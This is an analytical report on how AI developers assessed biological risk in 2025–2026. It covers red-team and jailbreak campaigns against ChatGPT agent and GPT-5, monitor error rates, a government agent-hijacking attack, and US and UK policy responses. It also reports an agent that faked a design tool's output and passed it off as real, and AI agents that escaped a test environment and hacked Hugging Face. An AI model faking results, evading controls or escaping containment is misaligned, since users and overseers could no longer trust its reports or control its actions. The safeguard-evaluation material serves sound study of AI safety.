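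OpenAI correctly expected stronger models. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 successor, outscored every model SecureBio had previously tested on three of its four knowledge benchmarks. In August 2026, OpenAI was still treating new versions of its GPT-5.6 models as High capability in biology.

### What testers found in ChatGPT agent

Most of the evidence for a real gain came from SecureBio, which had also helped build some of Anthropic's tests. Eight of its staff worked with a helpful-only version of the agent. They found it better than o3 on tasks that depend on gathering information from many sources, and roughly equal on other tasks.

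The clearest improvement was on World-Class Biology, a set of questions that only a few scientists could answer. SecureBio picked ten that rely on a thorough literature search and that o3 usually got wrong. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 had averaged 1.5 over ten runs. This is suggestive but not strong evidence, because a model with o3's average success rate of 15% per question would get four or more right about one time in twenty by luck. SecureBio also chose questions that o3 tended to fail, so a different model of equal ability would probably have scored higher.

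The other results were mixed:

- On 15 hard virology questions, the agent failed where o3 had failed.
- On two further sets of questions, it scored below o3. The product's behaviour seemed to change during testing, so that it answered after about 15 seconds of reasoning when it had previously searched at length.
- On a task about evading a control on access to pathogens, it was partly successful and got past an error that had usually stopped earlier models.
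- When it could not install a biological design tool, it wrote substitute programs and passed off their output as the tool's.

Two SecureBio virologists also questioned the agent for about ten hours. They noticed that it could handle several linked requests in one conversation, from background knowledge to experimental design, and that it cited obscure publications more accurately than earlier models. Benchmarks of separate questions would largely miss both improvements.

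OpenAI separately invited seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to use a helpful-only version for three to five hours each. They rated its success at the tasks they tried at an average of about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10. It came close to a subject expert on knowledge questions but did worse on tasks that required it to act, partly because of technical faults.

These experts expected the agent to help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields the most, perhaps by cutting days of research to minutes. They thought less experienced users would still lack laboratory skill and critical judgment. The model also made mistakes that could set back even a semi-experienced person by months and cost thousands of dollars. The expectation that people with more training would benefit most fits awkwardly with OpenAI's threshold for High capability, which is defined by help to novices. However,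 the experts did warn about a resourceful, persistent novice. OpenAI also analysed the threat from direct help to experts, which is outside the definition of High, and took measures against that before launch too.

OpenAI's automated tests showed little change. The agent did no better than earlier models on 350 virology questions. It had the best score on 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, but fell short of the median expert's 42%. These tests alone would have given OpenAI a weak case for moving the agent into a new class.

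### GPT-5 scored about the same as o3

The case based on test scores was even weaker for GPT-5. SecureBio ran its knowledge benchmarks ten times on each model and compared the averages with those of human experts, who answered questions matched to their specialties.

| SecureBio benchmark | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 41.4% | 42.0% | 22.6% |
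| The same test, text-only questions | 46.0% | 44.8% | n/a |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 53.7% | 58.3% | 30.8% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.0% | 49.2% | 32.4% |
| World-Class Biology | 47.6% | 44.1% | n/a |

The 0.6-point difference on the Virology Capabilities Test is smaller than the normal variation between runs of the same model. The largest gap in the table is o3's lead on human pathogens. Helpful-only versions of the two models scored 0.825 and 0.830 on a long design exercise. In OpenAI's own testing, gpt-5-thinking beat o3 by one percentage point on a new set of 156 questions about unpublished laboratory procedures, while o3 kept the top score on a test of tacit knowledge.

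OpenAI therefore gave the High label to a model about as capable in biology as one it had left below the threshold four months earlier. The tests do not show a jump in capability between April and August, so the label does not indicate one.

OpenAI's framework leaves borderline cases to judgment, so the company could decide the same question differently at different times without strictly contradicting itself. But if being "on the cusp" was reason enough for caution in August, it was arguably reason enough in April, when OpenAI used the same phrase about o3.

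By July, OpenAI had several months of experience with safeguards it had barely used in April. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, so a High label in April could have delayed o3 or obliged OpenAI to vouch for those safeguards before it had much experience with them. Neither system card gives this as a reason, but it seems likely that the timing of the declarations depended at least partly on when the safeguards were ready.

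That would be sensible if the safeguards were ready before the danger arrived, but more worrying if o3 was already dangerous in April. The evidence does not settle which. o3 at least had some protection. OpenAI tested its early monitor on 309 unsafe conversations, which red-teamers had produced in about a thousand hours, and the monitor missed four. But the test replayed old conversations, so it did not show what would happen if attackers changed their approach after being blocked.

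Flat scores are also imperfect evidence that the risk was flat. All the models in the table beat the human experts, so these benchmarks are less and less informative about what a novice could do with a model's help. SecureBio's own staff moved towards other methods. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *2025 in Review*, describe a shift from asking whether a model knows biology to asking whether it meaningfully expands harmful capabilities.

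### The safeguards

Once OpenAI treated a model as High, it justified the release by pointing to the safeguards and no longer to the model's limitations. Like Anthropic, OpenAI believed that an attacker would need help over weeks or months, so it concentrated on preventing universal jailbreaks. It built several layers of protection, reasoning that an attacker would have to defeat all of them.

**Refusal training.** OpenAI sorted biological content into three categories and trained its models to handle each differently. The models were to refuse help with weapons, which has no legitimate use; give no detailed practical instructions for high-risk "dual-use" work, which could serve medicine or a weapon; and answer requests for general scientific explanation. For GPT-5, OpenAI added a method called safe completions, which teaches the model to give the most useful answer that is still safe. Earlier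 training had relied more on having the model guess whether the user meant harm and then either answer fully or refuse.

ChatGPT agent responded safely to 87.9% of difficult prompts from red-teamers with relevant doctorates, compared with 92.1% for gpt-5-thinking and 82.9% for o3. On a second set of prompts, which resembled risky requests from real users, the agent responded safely to 96.9% and gpt-5-thinking to 95.7%. With training as its only safeguard, the agent would thus have responded unsafely to about one in eight of the red-teamers' prompts.

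Two more models check the user's messages, the agent's use of outside tools and the final answer. A fast topic classifier first decides whether the content concerns biology. If it does, a slower reasoning monitor decides which of the three categories the content belongs to and whether the user may see it.

| | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | 0.960 | 0.737 |
| Reasoning monitor, on hard cases | 0.838 | 0.647 |

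The topic classifier had a recall of 96%, meaning it missed 4% of biology content, which the reasoning monitor would then never examine. Its precision was about 74%, meaning about 26% of the content it flagged was not biology. This second error does little harm because the reasoning monitor can still let that content through.

The reasoning monitor's errors matter more. It missed about 16% of the content it should have caught, so a user could receive dangerous help. About 35% of what it flagged was acceptable, so a legitimate user could lose an answer. OpenAI chose to favour recall and accepted that the monitor would sometimes block safe uses.

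These figures come from a test that OpenAI built from borderline cases and from jailbreaks that had beaten an earlier version of the monitor, so the monitor probably misses a smaller share of ordinary dangerous requests. Attackers, however, look for hard cases like these. Precision could well be lower in everyday use because dangerous requests are rare. If one biology conversation in 1,000 were dangerous and the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones, it would flag about ten harmless conversations for each dangerous one.

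The agent's training, the classifier and the monitor should work better together than any one of them alone. If they failed independently, about 2% of the red-teamers' hard prompts would get a harmful answer past all three. A good jailbreak may defeat more than one layer at once, so the true figure could be higher. Even 2% would fall well short of the near perfection that Heidecke had called for in June.

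OpenAI did not repeat these measurements for GPT-5 because it used the same classifier and monitor. That decision was reasonable but carried some risk, since GPT-5's partial answers might be harder to classify than plain refusals.

OpenAI uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for users who are trying to make a biological threat. It can ban them, try to stop them returning under other accounts and, in extreme cases, inform the police. OpenAI tested this process on two days of red-team traffic. The system flagged every active red-teamer, and staff banned their accounts. Those testers were attacking intensively, though, and someone who spread a few careful questions over several accounts would be harder to spot.

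OpenAI was also building a trusted access program to give vetted institutions in biodefence and the life sciences a less restricted version. This version would give detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but not on weapons. According to OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), the company introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biological research, in April 2026. OpenAI also offered to sponsor access for trusted developers of biodefence tools.

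**The API's end-user identifier.** GPT-5 was the first High model that OpenAI offered through its API, which lets other companies build OpenAI's models into their own products. OpenAI often cannot tell whether a suspicious request comes from one of these companies or from one of the company's customers. It therefore introduced a "safety_identifier" field, where developers can give each end user a distinct label. OpenAI can then block one person without cutting off the whole product, or hold back answers to a flagged user until the monitor has checked them.

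The field was optional at first. If OpenAI saw repeated harmful requests, it would recommend that the developer use the field, and it might withdraw access from a developer that declined. OpenAI has agreements with some customers not to keep the model's answers. It still screens those answers for biological risk, but has less material for a later investigation.

OpenAI published much less about how it protects model weights. Both system cards contain a short, general description of access controls, monitoring and limits on outgoing data, without the detail Anthropic gave in May.

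### The novice quizzes

OpenAI also tested whether ChatGPT agent would help beginners. Through a vendor, it recruited contractors with backgrounds in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, but not in biology. A first wave of experienced red-teamers had already tried out the method. After spending at least a day getting used to the agent, each participant took two 60-minute quizzes requiring 10 to 15 long answers about a biological weapon. Participants could use search engines and other resources in both quizzes. They could use ChatGPT agent in one quiz and no language model in the other.

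| | Without ChatGPT agent | With ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| First weapon | 44.7% ± 4.3% (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9% (48 people) |
| Second weapon | 37.8% ± 7.4% (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7% (33 people) |

Participants with the agent scored 5.8 points higher on the first subject and 0.9 points lower on the second. The ± figures are 95% confidence intervals. If the groups are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 15 on the first subject, and from a loss of about 13 to a gain of about 11 on the second.

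OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, defined as a Cohen's d of 0.6. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. Based on the published intervals, the standard deviation on the first subject appears to have been roughly 22 points, so a d of 0.6 would be a gain of about 13 points. The observed gain was a d of roughly 0.26.

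The company then tested whether the effect was greater than 0.6. A small p-value, usually below 0.05, would have been evidence that it was. The p-values were 0.95 for the first subject and 0.99 for the second. Values this high suggest that the true effect was below 0.6, and the evidence for this is quite clear for the second subject but borderline for the first. A p-value of 0.95 does not mean there is a 95% chance that the agent makes no difference. The effect could still be 0.3, which might matter if very many people had access to the product.

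A more basic limit is that participants used a pre-release version of the product with its safeguards on. If they learned little, the model may have had little to offer, or the safeguards may have blocked useful answers. The quizzes therefore do not measure the model's underlying capability, which is what the High threshold concerns. They also do not conflict with Anthropic's planning trial, in which participants used models without safeguards.

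The result is mildly reassuring as a test of the safeguards. But OpenAI also cited the quizzes as evidence that users were unlikely to piece together dangerous information over several sessions, and it repeated the argument for GPT-5 without describing a new trial. A one-hour quiz is weak evidence about an attacker who, by OpenAI's own account, would need to persist for weeks or months.

### Attempts to break the safeguards

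Before ChatGPT agent's release, 16 experienced red-teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety tried to extract dangerous information from it. They sent OpenAI 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded its internal risk thresholds. OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses behind these 16 or decided on review that its policy allowed the content. FAR.AI spent 40 hours testing the agent and found three partial weaknesses, each of which defeated some but not all layers of safeguards. It warned that the system depended heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, which could be a single point of failure. FAR.AI still found the agent more resistant than other models it had tested in a comparable way.

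OpenAI ran several larger campaigns for GPT-5. In one, nineteen red-teamers with doctorates in biology attacked the model through the API for ten days, sharing their discoveries as they went. They reported 46 possible jailbreaks in about 380 hours of work. Most of the reports included some forbidden content, but OpenAI judged only three, or roughly one per 127 hours, to be specific and actionable enough to help someone develop a weapon. OpenAI said its monitor would have blocked all three.

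Participants on a platform run by the security company Gray Swan made 28,367 attempts and submitted 277 high-quality jailbreaks, a success rate of 0.98%. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of at least one success. But OpenAI reviewed 60 of the successful examples and found that the monitor would have blocked 58 and that the other two were not harmful. An attacker would also risk a ban, and the system blocked these participants about once every four messages.

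FAR.AI returned to test GPT-5 for 80 hours. It found no way to evade every layer of the monitoring system and still get good answers. One attack might have bypassed the whole system, but it made the model's answers much worse. UK AISI, which OpenAI says began testing the company's biological safeguards in May, found a jailbreak that got past all of them.

Private testing thus suggested that a successful attack would be difficult but not impossible. OpenAI accepted that people might discover new universal jailbreaks after release, and relied on a bug bounty and a rapid repair process to handle them. OpenAI itself decided which reports were actionable and which of those its monitor would have stopped. It also withheld some details that could help attackers, which is reasonable but prevents outsiders from checking the count of three.

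### How outside experts received the decisions

Teran, a consultant to NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards* for acting without definitive evidence of danger and for publishing so much about its tests. Teran's assessment left open how well the safeguards would resist jailbreaks, how OpenAI would vet researchers for trusted access, and how quickly it could detect and stop a malicious user.

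*OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, also gave the company credit but objected that the public was relying on "the good graces of AI companies". On this view, rules were still needed despite OpenAI's good conduct, because other developers were less careful. xAI, for instance, had released Grok 4 a week earlier without any safety information.

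*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, by the analyst behind AI Lab Watch, a website that follows developers' safety practices, argues that companies publish test results without explaining how they interpret them or what result would change their minds. OpenAI's two declarations have this problem. The company published dozens of scores for o3, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, but an outsider could not use them to work out why it left o3 below High and treated the other two as High.

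## The US response in 2025: voluntary testing, federal restraint and state disclosure laws

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body with its own access to the models, could have checked the companies' reasoning, but neither CAISI nor any other federal body appears to have responded directly to the three declarations. No agency publicly confirmed or disputed that Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent or GPT-5 might help a novice, and none required other developers to take similar precautions.

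The federal government's closest response to the declarations was the White House's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, six days after the declaration on ChatGPT agent. The timing was probably a coincidence, because President Trump had called in January for a plan within 180 days. The White House accepted the underlying concern, writing in the plan that AI "could create new pathways for malicious actors" to make harmful pathogens. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, opens with this passage.

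The plan, though, offers developers testing and creates no new duties for them. *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, a commentary from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, says the plan asks CAISI to lead evaluations of frontier systems "in partnership with frontier AI developers". The plan's firmest biosecurity measure applies instead to institutions that receive federal research money, which would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and customers. The plan calls for enforcement of this requirement rather than reliance on voluntary promises.

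Screening DNA orders is sensible because an attacker may need materials whichever chatbot they use. Hopkins expected a revised screening framework by 1 August 2025, but the White House did not release its policy until 5 November 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service, the policy puts the work of compliance on DNA suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on AI developers. It also binds only buyers with federal funding, so a privately funded amateur could still look for a supplier that does not screen.

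### What CAISI could do

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards and does not regulate AI companies. In August 2024, CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. The developer provided the model, CAISI tested it and reported its findings to the developer, and the developer decided how to respond. CAISI had no power to demand models from companies that had not agreed to share them, or to delay a release because of the test results.

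The public can see almost none of CAISI's biological work. OpenAI wrote in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (September 2025) that CAISI had been evaluating the company's models for more than a year, including their chemical and biological capabilities, but the post gave no scores or conclusions. Anthropic likewise did not disclose what the US testers had found in Claude Opus 4. The public therefore cannot tell whether CAISI agreed with all three declarations or thought any of them premature or overdue.

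OpenAI published much more about a separate project in July 2025, in which CAISI tested the security of ChatGPT agent, not its biological capabilities. CAISI checked whether an outsider could take over the agent while it was working for someone else. It found two new vulnerabilities that looked useless at first because of OpenAI's other protections. CAISI then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents to build an attack that worked about half the time. A sophisticated attacker could have controlled the computer systems that the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

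That is a good result for voluntary testing, but also an easy case. A flaw that exposes customers' accounts is bad for OpenAI's business, and the company could repair it without withdrawing the product. A harder case would be a finding that a model was too dangerous to sell with its existing safeguards. The company and the government might then disagree, and the agreements gave CAISI no way to insist. The security test does not show what would happen then. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT agent but did its later attacks on the version already released, so even in this project the product's release did not depend on passing CAISI's tests.

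OpenAI's biological safeguards did get intensive government testing in 2025, but from UK AISI.

Hopkins recommended that CAISI concentrate on pandemic-scale risks, because running dozens of expensive tests for every kind of biological harm would be hard to sustain and the companies were already doing much of this testing. CSIS wanted CAISI to also examine specialised biological design tools, with help from a federal taskforce on AI and national security.

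The Action Plan gave CAISI a central role in evaluating models, but the same administration proposed cutting the budgets of both NIST and CAISI. CSIS considered both organisations essential to the plan and warned that the cuts threatened their expertise and their contacts with industry. The cuts were not final, because Congress decides how much agencies receive, but the proposal would have made it harder for CAISI to hire from the few people who understand both AI and biology.

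### The loss of biosecurity staff

The White House also had fewer people to act on a warning. By the end of the Biden administration, a team of about 30 people worked on biological security, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*, which relays a Washington Post investigation of August 2026. The team coordinated the agencies that deal with biological hazards and gave scientific advice to senior officials. The Trump administration cut the team, and at times nobody in the White House worked solely on biosecurity.

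The administration also closed the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy and a health security unit in the National Security Council. It broke up parts of the Department of Homeland Security and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that handled biological threats. This account relies on former officials, who may be unsympathetic to the changes, but a White House official did not address questions about staffing. The official said the administration's commitment on AI and biological risks was "clear and ongoing" and pointed to the Action Plan.

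The cuts probably did not cause the federal silence about the declarations, since an administration that opposed new AI rules might have stayed silent even with a full team. But they left the government more dependent on what companies chose to tell it. OpenAI invited more than 50 government experts to a biodefence summit in July 2025, and by August 2026 it had held several briefings on biological risk with the White House and half a dozen agencies. By then the government had regained some capacity, as the pandemic office had reopened in spring 2026, after an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

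### The attempt to stop the states

With no federal rules on AI, state legislatures began writing their own, and the federal government spent much of 2025 trying to stop them. On 22 May 2025, the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on most state regulation of AI as one provision of a large tax and spending bill. The moratorium would have barred states from enforcing rules on AI models without creating any federal rules to replace them.

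Supporters of the proposed ban on state AI laws argued that companies could not be expected to follow 50 different sets of rules and that the confusion would help China. The decisive objection was that Congress had offered nothing in exchange. Several Republicans also wanted to keep their own states' laws, including those protecting children and musicians. A late compromise to shorten the ban to five years collapsed, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

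In November, some members of Congress wanted to revive the idea by putting similar language in the annual defence bill. A bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general wrote to oppose it, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025), and congressional leaders left the language out.

President Trump then acted without Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstructed a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains. The order called for a Justice Department task force to sue states and for the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considered most onerous. The Federal Communications Commission was also considering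 whether it could override state rules. California's attorney general opposed that inquiry in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*.

The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, could direct federal agencies but could not repeal state laws. To remove a state law, the administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress. New York's governor signed a frontier AI law about a week after the order and finalised it in March 2026, and California officials were still applying their state's frontier AI law in August 2026.

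Attention therefore returned to Congress, where the proposed bargain changed:

- In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would override state AI laws for three years. It would also write some existing federal programs into law, according to Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports.
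- In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state laws but give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

The Senate draft differs greatly from the 2025 moratorium because it would give a federal body the authority over releases that CAISI lacked, though states would still lose power. Neither draft had become law by mid-November. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) forecasts that the patchwork of state laws will survive the midterm elections, although a federal standard has become more likely with Democrats due to control both chambers from January 2027. Meanwhile, the executive branch had used a voluntary testing framework and export controls to influence releases.

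### What the companies wanted, and the charge of regulatory capture

Anthropic opposed the moratorium. In a June 2025 New York Times article, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a ten-year ban too blunt and asked Congress for a national transparency standard instead. In September the company endorsed California's bill, SB 53, but repeated that it preferred a federal rule. In June 2026 it proposed a framework that went beyond disclosure. Developers would have to test for catastrophic risks, reduce them, publish their findings and answer to a government agency, according to the Congressional Research Service.

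OpenAI was more worried about overlapping state rules. A September 2025 news report, *California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53*, describes a letter in which the company, without naming the bill, urged Governor Gavin Newsom to avoid "duplication and inconsistencies". OpenAI wanted California to treat companies as compliant if they already met federal or European arrangements. There was no federal statute, so "federal" could only have meant something like OpenAI's voluntary agreement with CAISI. OpenAI would then have met a legal duty through an agreement it was free to abandon.

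In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The term usually refers to an industry gaining control of its regulator, but Sacks meant that Anthropic was exaggerating the dangers of AI to obtain rules that it could afford and start-ups could not. He also held the company mainly responsible for the wave of state bills.

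Amodei replied a week later. He said that Anthropic agreed with the administration on many parts of AI policy, had consistently preferred a national standard, and supported SB 53 only because Congress had not produced one. He added that the bill exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its main duties, and that Anthropic sells to many start-ups and has no interest in harming them.

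The accusation has some merit. Anthropic gave technical assistance on SB 53, according to the San Francisco Public Press, and the law requires documents that Anthropic was already publishing. Complying would cost Anthropic less than it would cost a large rival that had no safety framework. But the revenue limit makes SB 53 a poor way to hinder start-ups, and the bill's author also negotiated with TechNet, a trade group for large technology companies. The charge of fear-mongering is harder to assess, because it depends on whether the biological risk is real. Before California required anything, Anthropic had at least accepted disadvantages because of that risk, including extra computing and wrongly blocked answers.

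### How SB 53 works

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Newsom vetoed his more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024. SB 53 passed the Assembly by 57 votes to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, less than two months after the GPT-5 declaration, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

The law applies to a "frontier developer", meaning one that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. This is ten times the European threshold for systemic risk. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers must report serious incidents but need only publish a fairly basic report on each model. Computing power is easy to measure but is an imperfect sign of danger. If developers learn to reach the same biological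 capability with less computing, some worrying models will fall below the threshold.

A large frontier developer must do the following:

1. Publish a safety framework. It must state the developer's capability thresholds for catastrophic risks, the measures it takes to reduce them and its internal governance, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* summarises. It must also cover the security of unreleased model weights. The developer reviews the framework every year and publishes any material change within 30 days.
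2. Publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. According to Brookings, this includes the model's capabilities, intended uses and restrictions, and the results of the catastrophic risk assessments.
3. Send California's Office of Emergency Services regular assessments of the risks from using its models inside the company, normally every three months.
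4. Report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. The deadline falls to 24 hours when people are in immediate danger of being killed or badly hurt. From 2027 the office will publish anonymised annual summaries, according to McGuireWoods (2025).
5. Give employees an anonymous way to report dangers or violations. The law also forbids retaliation against people who report safety risks, and a whistleblower who wins in court can recover legal fees, as the National Law Review notes.

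The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It lists expert-level help with a biological weapon as one way this could happen. The law's thresholds for casualties and damage are far below those in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. A company may therefore have to discuss biological risks that its own policy treats as too small to trigger stronger safeguards.

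The law requires developers to report only four kinds of incident. Two of them, stolen or altered model weights and loss of control of a model, count only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. The other two are actual harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A universal jailbreak that gave a stranger detailed biological guidance would not normally qualify if nobody had yet been harmed. The law therefore leaves developers to decide whether to disclose such a failure, which both companies' biological safeguards were meant to prevent.

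### A duty to keep promises that the company writes

SB 53 requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, but it "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures, according to an analysis by committee staff at the California State Assembly. It does not define how much biological help from a model is too much, and it does not require classifiers, security controls or a delay. A developer could set a high threshold, use weak safeguards and still comply if it disclosed both honestly.

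Once the developer has published its framework, however, failing to comply with it is a violation under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. The section also covers missing documents, prohibited false statements and unreported incidents. Penalties depend on the severity of the violation and can reach $1 million per violation. Only the state attorney general can sue.

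The three declarations of 2025 show how much enforcement of SB 53 would depend on the wording of a developer's framework. If the law had already been in force and had covered these models, the attorney general could have pointed to a specific broken commitment if Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 at the second level without the rule-out its policy required. OpenAI's policy left more to judgment. If the company had decided in August that GPT-5 was not High, as it had decided about o3 in April, a violation would have been very hard to prove.

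This gives developers an incentive to write vaguely, because a promise to weigh all the evidence creates almost no legal risk, unlike a precise promise. SB 53 also lets developers change a promise that becomes inconvenient, as long as they publish the new version and justify it, though public criticism may discourage them.

The maximum fine is also small for companies of this size. One violation in California could bring a fine of up to $1 million, about 0.05% of the $2 billion in annualized revenue that Anthropic had passed when it released Claude Opus 4. The European Union's percentage limit, 3%, would allow a fine of $60 million on the same revenue. A developer would pay more in California for many violations, and a lawsuit could embarrass it, but the fine alone would not deter a profitable release.

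SB 53's clearest achievement is to make some disclosure compulsory. Before 2026, a large developer could release a frontier model in California without publishing a safety framework or the results of any biological tests. The law ended that option for companies and models above its size limits.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version went well beyond disclosure. It would have prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if they had followed their own policies.

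Governor Kathy Hochul objected that New York's RAISE Act imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026. The amendments moved the act much closer to California's SB 53. They also defined large developers by revenue instead of computing, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

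Large developers will have to write, publish and follow a safety framework, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Hochul's office announced the reporting deadline and the penalties when she signed the act in December.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | The same |
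| Developers with the most duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | The same |
| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | The same |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Another law firm, Fisher Phillips, calls the final act narrower and less punitive than the June version. New York will be somewhat stricter than California on deadlines and repeat offences, but developers will still choose their own thresholds and safeguards. Because the two laws are similar, a company that complies in California will have done most of the work needed to comply in New York. This weakens the complaint about 50 conflicting sets of rules, at least for catastrophic risk.

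### SB 53 in its first year

In February 2026, a watchdog group made the first public accusation that a developer had violated SB 53. It alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without keeping its own safety commitments (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance". The watchdog could not sue under SB 53, and the attorney general does not appear to have brought a case.

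A more serious test came in July, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. At a state hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local. This was probably because nobody was physically hurt. The public learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators rather than through California's reporting system. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Wiener thought Newsom had been wrong to choose the narrower law over SB 1047.

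The attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation anyway and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued on 16 November, alleging that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without the necessary safeguards, made deceptive promises about safety, and became a "public nuisance" under state law. He wants a court to order changes and take away any profits from those practices, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed findings.

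The central claims that Boone describes rest on older and more general law than SB 53. This has some advantages for the state, because a court can order a company to change its conduct and the possible cost is not limited to $1 million per violation. But the outcome is uncertain, because judges will have to decide whether a doctrine that long predates AI covers the way a company tests its models. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation and answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. If the accusation is true, the disclosures SB 53 requires did not give the state enough information to investigate a serious incident.

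Biological risk also reached the courts that month. On 12 November, Public Citizen and three other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI to stop them developing advanced systems that the groups say spread the means to make biological weapons and carry out cyberattacks. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026) announced the case. The defendants include both companies that had issued declarations in 2025. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act provides for the halt to development that the groups want.

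## The UK response: government testing without an AI law, 2025 to 2026

The British government had no more legal power over Anthropic and OpenAI than the American government did. Its testing body, UK AISI, spent much of 2025 trying to break the safeguards accompanying the three declarations. UK AISI could tell a developer that its safeguards had failed, but the developer decided what to do about it.

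### A testing body that works by invitation

The government set up the institute in 2023 and recruited many of its staff from the companies whose models it tests. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes staff who used to work at OpenAI and Google, and reports that other countries had begun to treat the institute as an example to follow. By October 2026 it had over a hundred technical experts, according to the AI minister's speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). The institute has good access to ministers. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, according to the AI Security Institute.

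In February 2025 the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name, which the science and technology department, DSIT (2025), called a "reset". Critics thought the institute's remit had narrowed. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London, told Fortune (2025) that the government no longer seemed to treat bias and discrimination as a priority. The change did not hurt the institute's work on biological weapons, because these are a security problem.

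UK AISI cannot order a company to hand over a model, fix a weakness or postpone a launch. It has agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and both companies describe the work as voluntary. On 12 September 2025, each published an account of what it had shared with the institute and CAISI. Neither account mentioned a commitment to share every future model or a right for the testers to delay a release.

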